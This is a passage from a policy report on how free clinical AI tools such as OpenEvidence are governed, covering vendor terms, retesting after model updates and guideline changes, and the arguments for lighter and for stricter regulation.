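All this advice assumes that the hospital knows about a tool and has some influence over its vendor. But a physician can open a free account without telling anyone. The hospital can still add the product to its inventory, but no contract requires the vendor to announce updates, share test results or help investigate an injury. The hospital also cannot see what the physician asked or what the tool answered.

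OpenEvidence's terms leave clinicians with most of the responsibility. Its *Network Terms of Use* (2025) says that the company provides information for "educational and informational purposes only", that users are solely responsible for evaluating it, and that content can change without notice. Yet the app's listing in Apple's store advertises "Clinical Decision Support" with accurate answers at the point of care. PrescriberPoint's *AI Terms of Use Rider*, for another drug information tool, forbids people from using its AI for clinical decision support.

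Publishers that edit their content also distinguish reviewed text from software-generated text. EBSCO's *Terms of Use for DynaMed, DynaMedex, Dynamic Health, DynaMed Decisions* state that licensed medical professionals have reviewed the information on its sites, except for output that the software generates for the user. A clinician may see both kinds of text under the same brand.

OpenEvidence's enterprise offer could narrow this gap. Pennic reports that the company has partnerships with more than 500 health systems and provider groups. Any US health system or practice can now get institutional access, a privacy agreement and help with the launch, with no licence fee. A hospital that accepts would at least have an official relationship with the vendor, and could ask for usage data and notice of changes. However, the announcement contains no commitment to notify hospitals of model updates.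 Clinicians could also keep using personal accounts, or switch to a different free tool if the hospital's version felt slower.

### A model update

A vendor could replace the model behind its tool overnight with one that is better on average but more often drops the words "at least two of" from dosing rules.

| Setting | Who should notice | Who retests | Who tells clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tool exempt from device law, on a personal account | Vendor | Vendor, if it chooses | Vendor, if it chooses |
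| Medical device in the US or EU | Maker | Maker, with outside review of some significant changes | Maker |
| Software the NHS in England has bought | Maker and hospital | Both review their safety cases | Hospital and maker |
| US hospital following the Duke advice | Vendor, by agreement, and the tool's named owner | Deployment team, if the change affects safety | Deployment team |

Every step in the first row depends on the vendor. Physicians would probably notice a new screen design but not a small rise in dosing errors, because each physician sees only a few answers about any one drug.

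In the other rows, somebody is responsible for the work, but it is still difficult. When OpenEvidence made Osler its default model in September 2026, any hospital that had tested the previous default needed new results. If the rate of material errors doubled from 2% to 4%, a hospital that used a different random sample of questions for each version would need about 1,100 questions per sample to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Asking both versions the same questions would reduce the number, but clinicians would still have to mark the answers. A test of 50 questions would probably find about one error before the update and two after it, which is too small a difference to show that the error rate had changed.

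It makes more sense for the vendor to run the large test once for each version and publish the results. Hospitals could then check the cases specific to their site, such as questions that depend on their own protocols. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals require vendors to highlight version changes that may affect safety. A large health system can insist on this more easily than a rural clinic.

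### A guideline change

The tool can also become unsafe when the vendor changes nothing. In 2025, US heart associations lowered their risk threshold for blood pressure drugs from 10% to 7.5%, so a tool that still used the old threshold was out of date. Rules that require a review after a product update would not apply.

In principle, the vendor should be the first to notice an outdated source, because it maintains the index. For drug information, the FDA says that exempt software should keep its information current, display its source prominently and give users a way to reach an up-to-date version, such as a direct link to the official drug label. A physician who opens that link can check the current label, but a date beside an old blood pressure guideline helps her only if she knows that a newer one exists.

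Before retesting a tool, a hospital has to revise any answer key written before the guideline changed. The old key still contains the 10% threshold, so a tool that follows the new guideline would lose marks and an outdated one would pass. The automated method that Google researchers used with *BMJ Best Practice* could help to find the affected questions, though clinicians should check the new answers. Adding the new guideline to the index is not enough, since even the best model in the ChronoEvo tests sometimes gave wrong advice when it was given the new text.

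Nobody has a clear duty to notify physicians who received the old advice from an exempt tool. An NHS hospital could log the hazard and warn its staff, and a device maker may have to issue a correction if the outdated advice creates a serious risk. If the physician used a personal account, the man with a risk of 8.4% may go without a drug until someone happens to review his treatment. Unlike TPP, which had its QRISK2 scores, a vendor that has not kept its answers cannot search for such patients.

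### The case for light regulation

Supporters of light regulation emphasise the harm of having no advice. A doctor in a small clinic may have no specialist to call and no subscription to an edited reference. Landi (2026), in *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*, reports plans to bring OpenEvidence to physicians in low- and middle-income countries in Africa and Asia. In the Kenyan audit, many plans were unsafe before the clinicians saw any AI advice, so there is much room for improvement. But the later trial found no significant improvement in patients' outcomes, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

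Slow reviews can also endanger patients. If a regulator took nine months to review each new model, clinicians would spend that time using an older one, which may be less safe. In the experiment on misleading input, GPT-4o repeated far more of the potentially fatal steps than a much newer model did. Tools need to be updated even faster when clinical guidelines change.

Strict rules may also lead clinicians to use riskier products. When OpenEvidence left Europe, some of its users probably turned to general chatbots instead of textbooks. General models made more potentially severe errors than the clinical tools in the NOHARM benchmark but did better than them in the *Nature Medicine* comparison, so whether the chatbots are riskier depends on which test is the better guide to safety.

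### The case for stricter regulation

Light regulation works best when users can recognise a bad product and stop using it. Physicians can tell whether an answer is quick and readable, but they rarely learn whether it injured a patient. A vendor could therefore gain users with a fast, fluent tool that makes more dangerous mistakes than its rivals. Di Bello and Angioni add that doctors may lower their guard when software cites journals and uses clinical language. One fault can also affect patients in thousands of clinics before anybody connects the cases.

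The US exemption relies heavily on the clinician's review, and the planted-error experiments suggest such review is a weak control. *Free, open and unaccountable?*, an article on Elsevier's website, argues that clinicians should not be the final safeguard for tools without clear governance or validation. Elsevier sells a competing tool and would benefit if hospitals restricted free ones, but the experiments support the article's point.

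Leaving safety to hospitals also favours rich ones. Duke Health can assign specialists to investigate flagged events, but a small hospital may have no employee who understands how the tool works. Joyce and colleagues warn of an "AI divide" between communities. A national requirement for vendors to test each version would protect patients at both kinds of hospital.

The two sides disagree most about review before release, which can delay access. Requirements that apply after release would delay it much less. A regulator could require vendors to announce model changes, publish test results for each version, and store every answer with its sources and the model that generated it. Storing answers creates privacy risks, especially when they draw on patient records, and clinicians may ignore frequent notices. But if a vendor found an outdated guideline in its index, it could search the stored answers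 for those that relied on it and warn the clinicians who received them.
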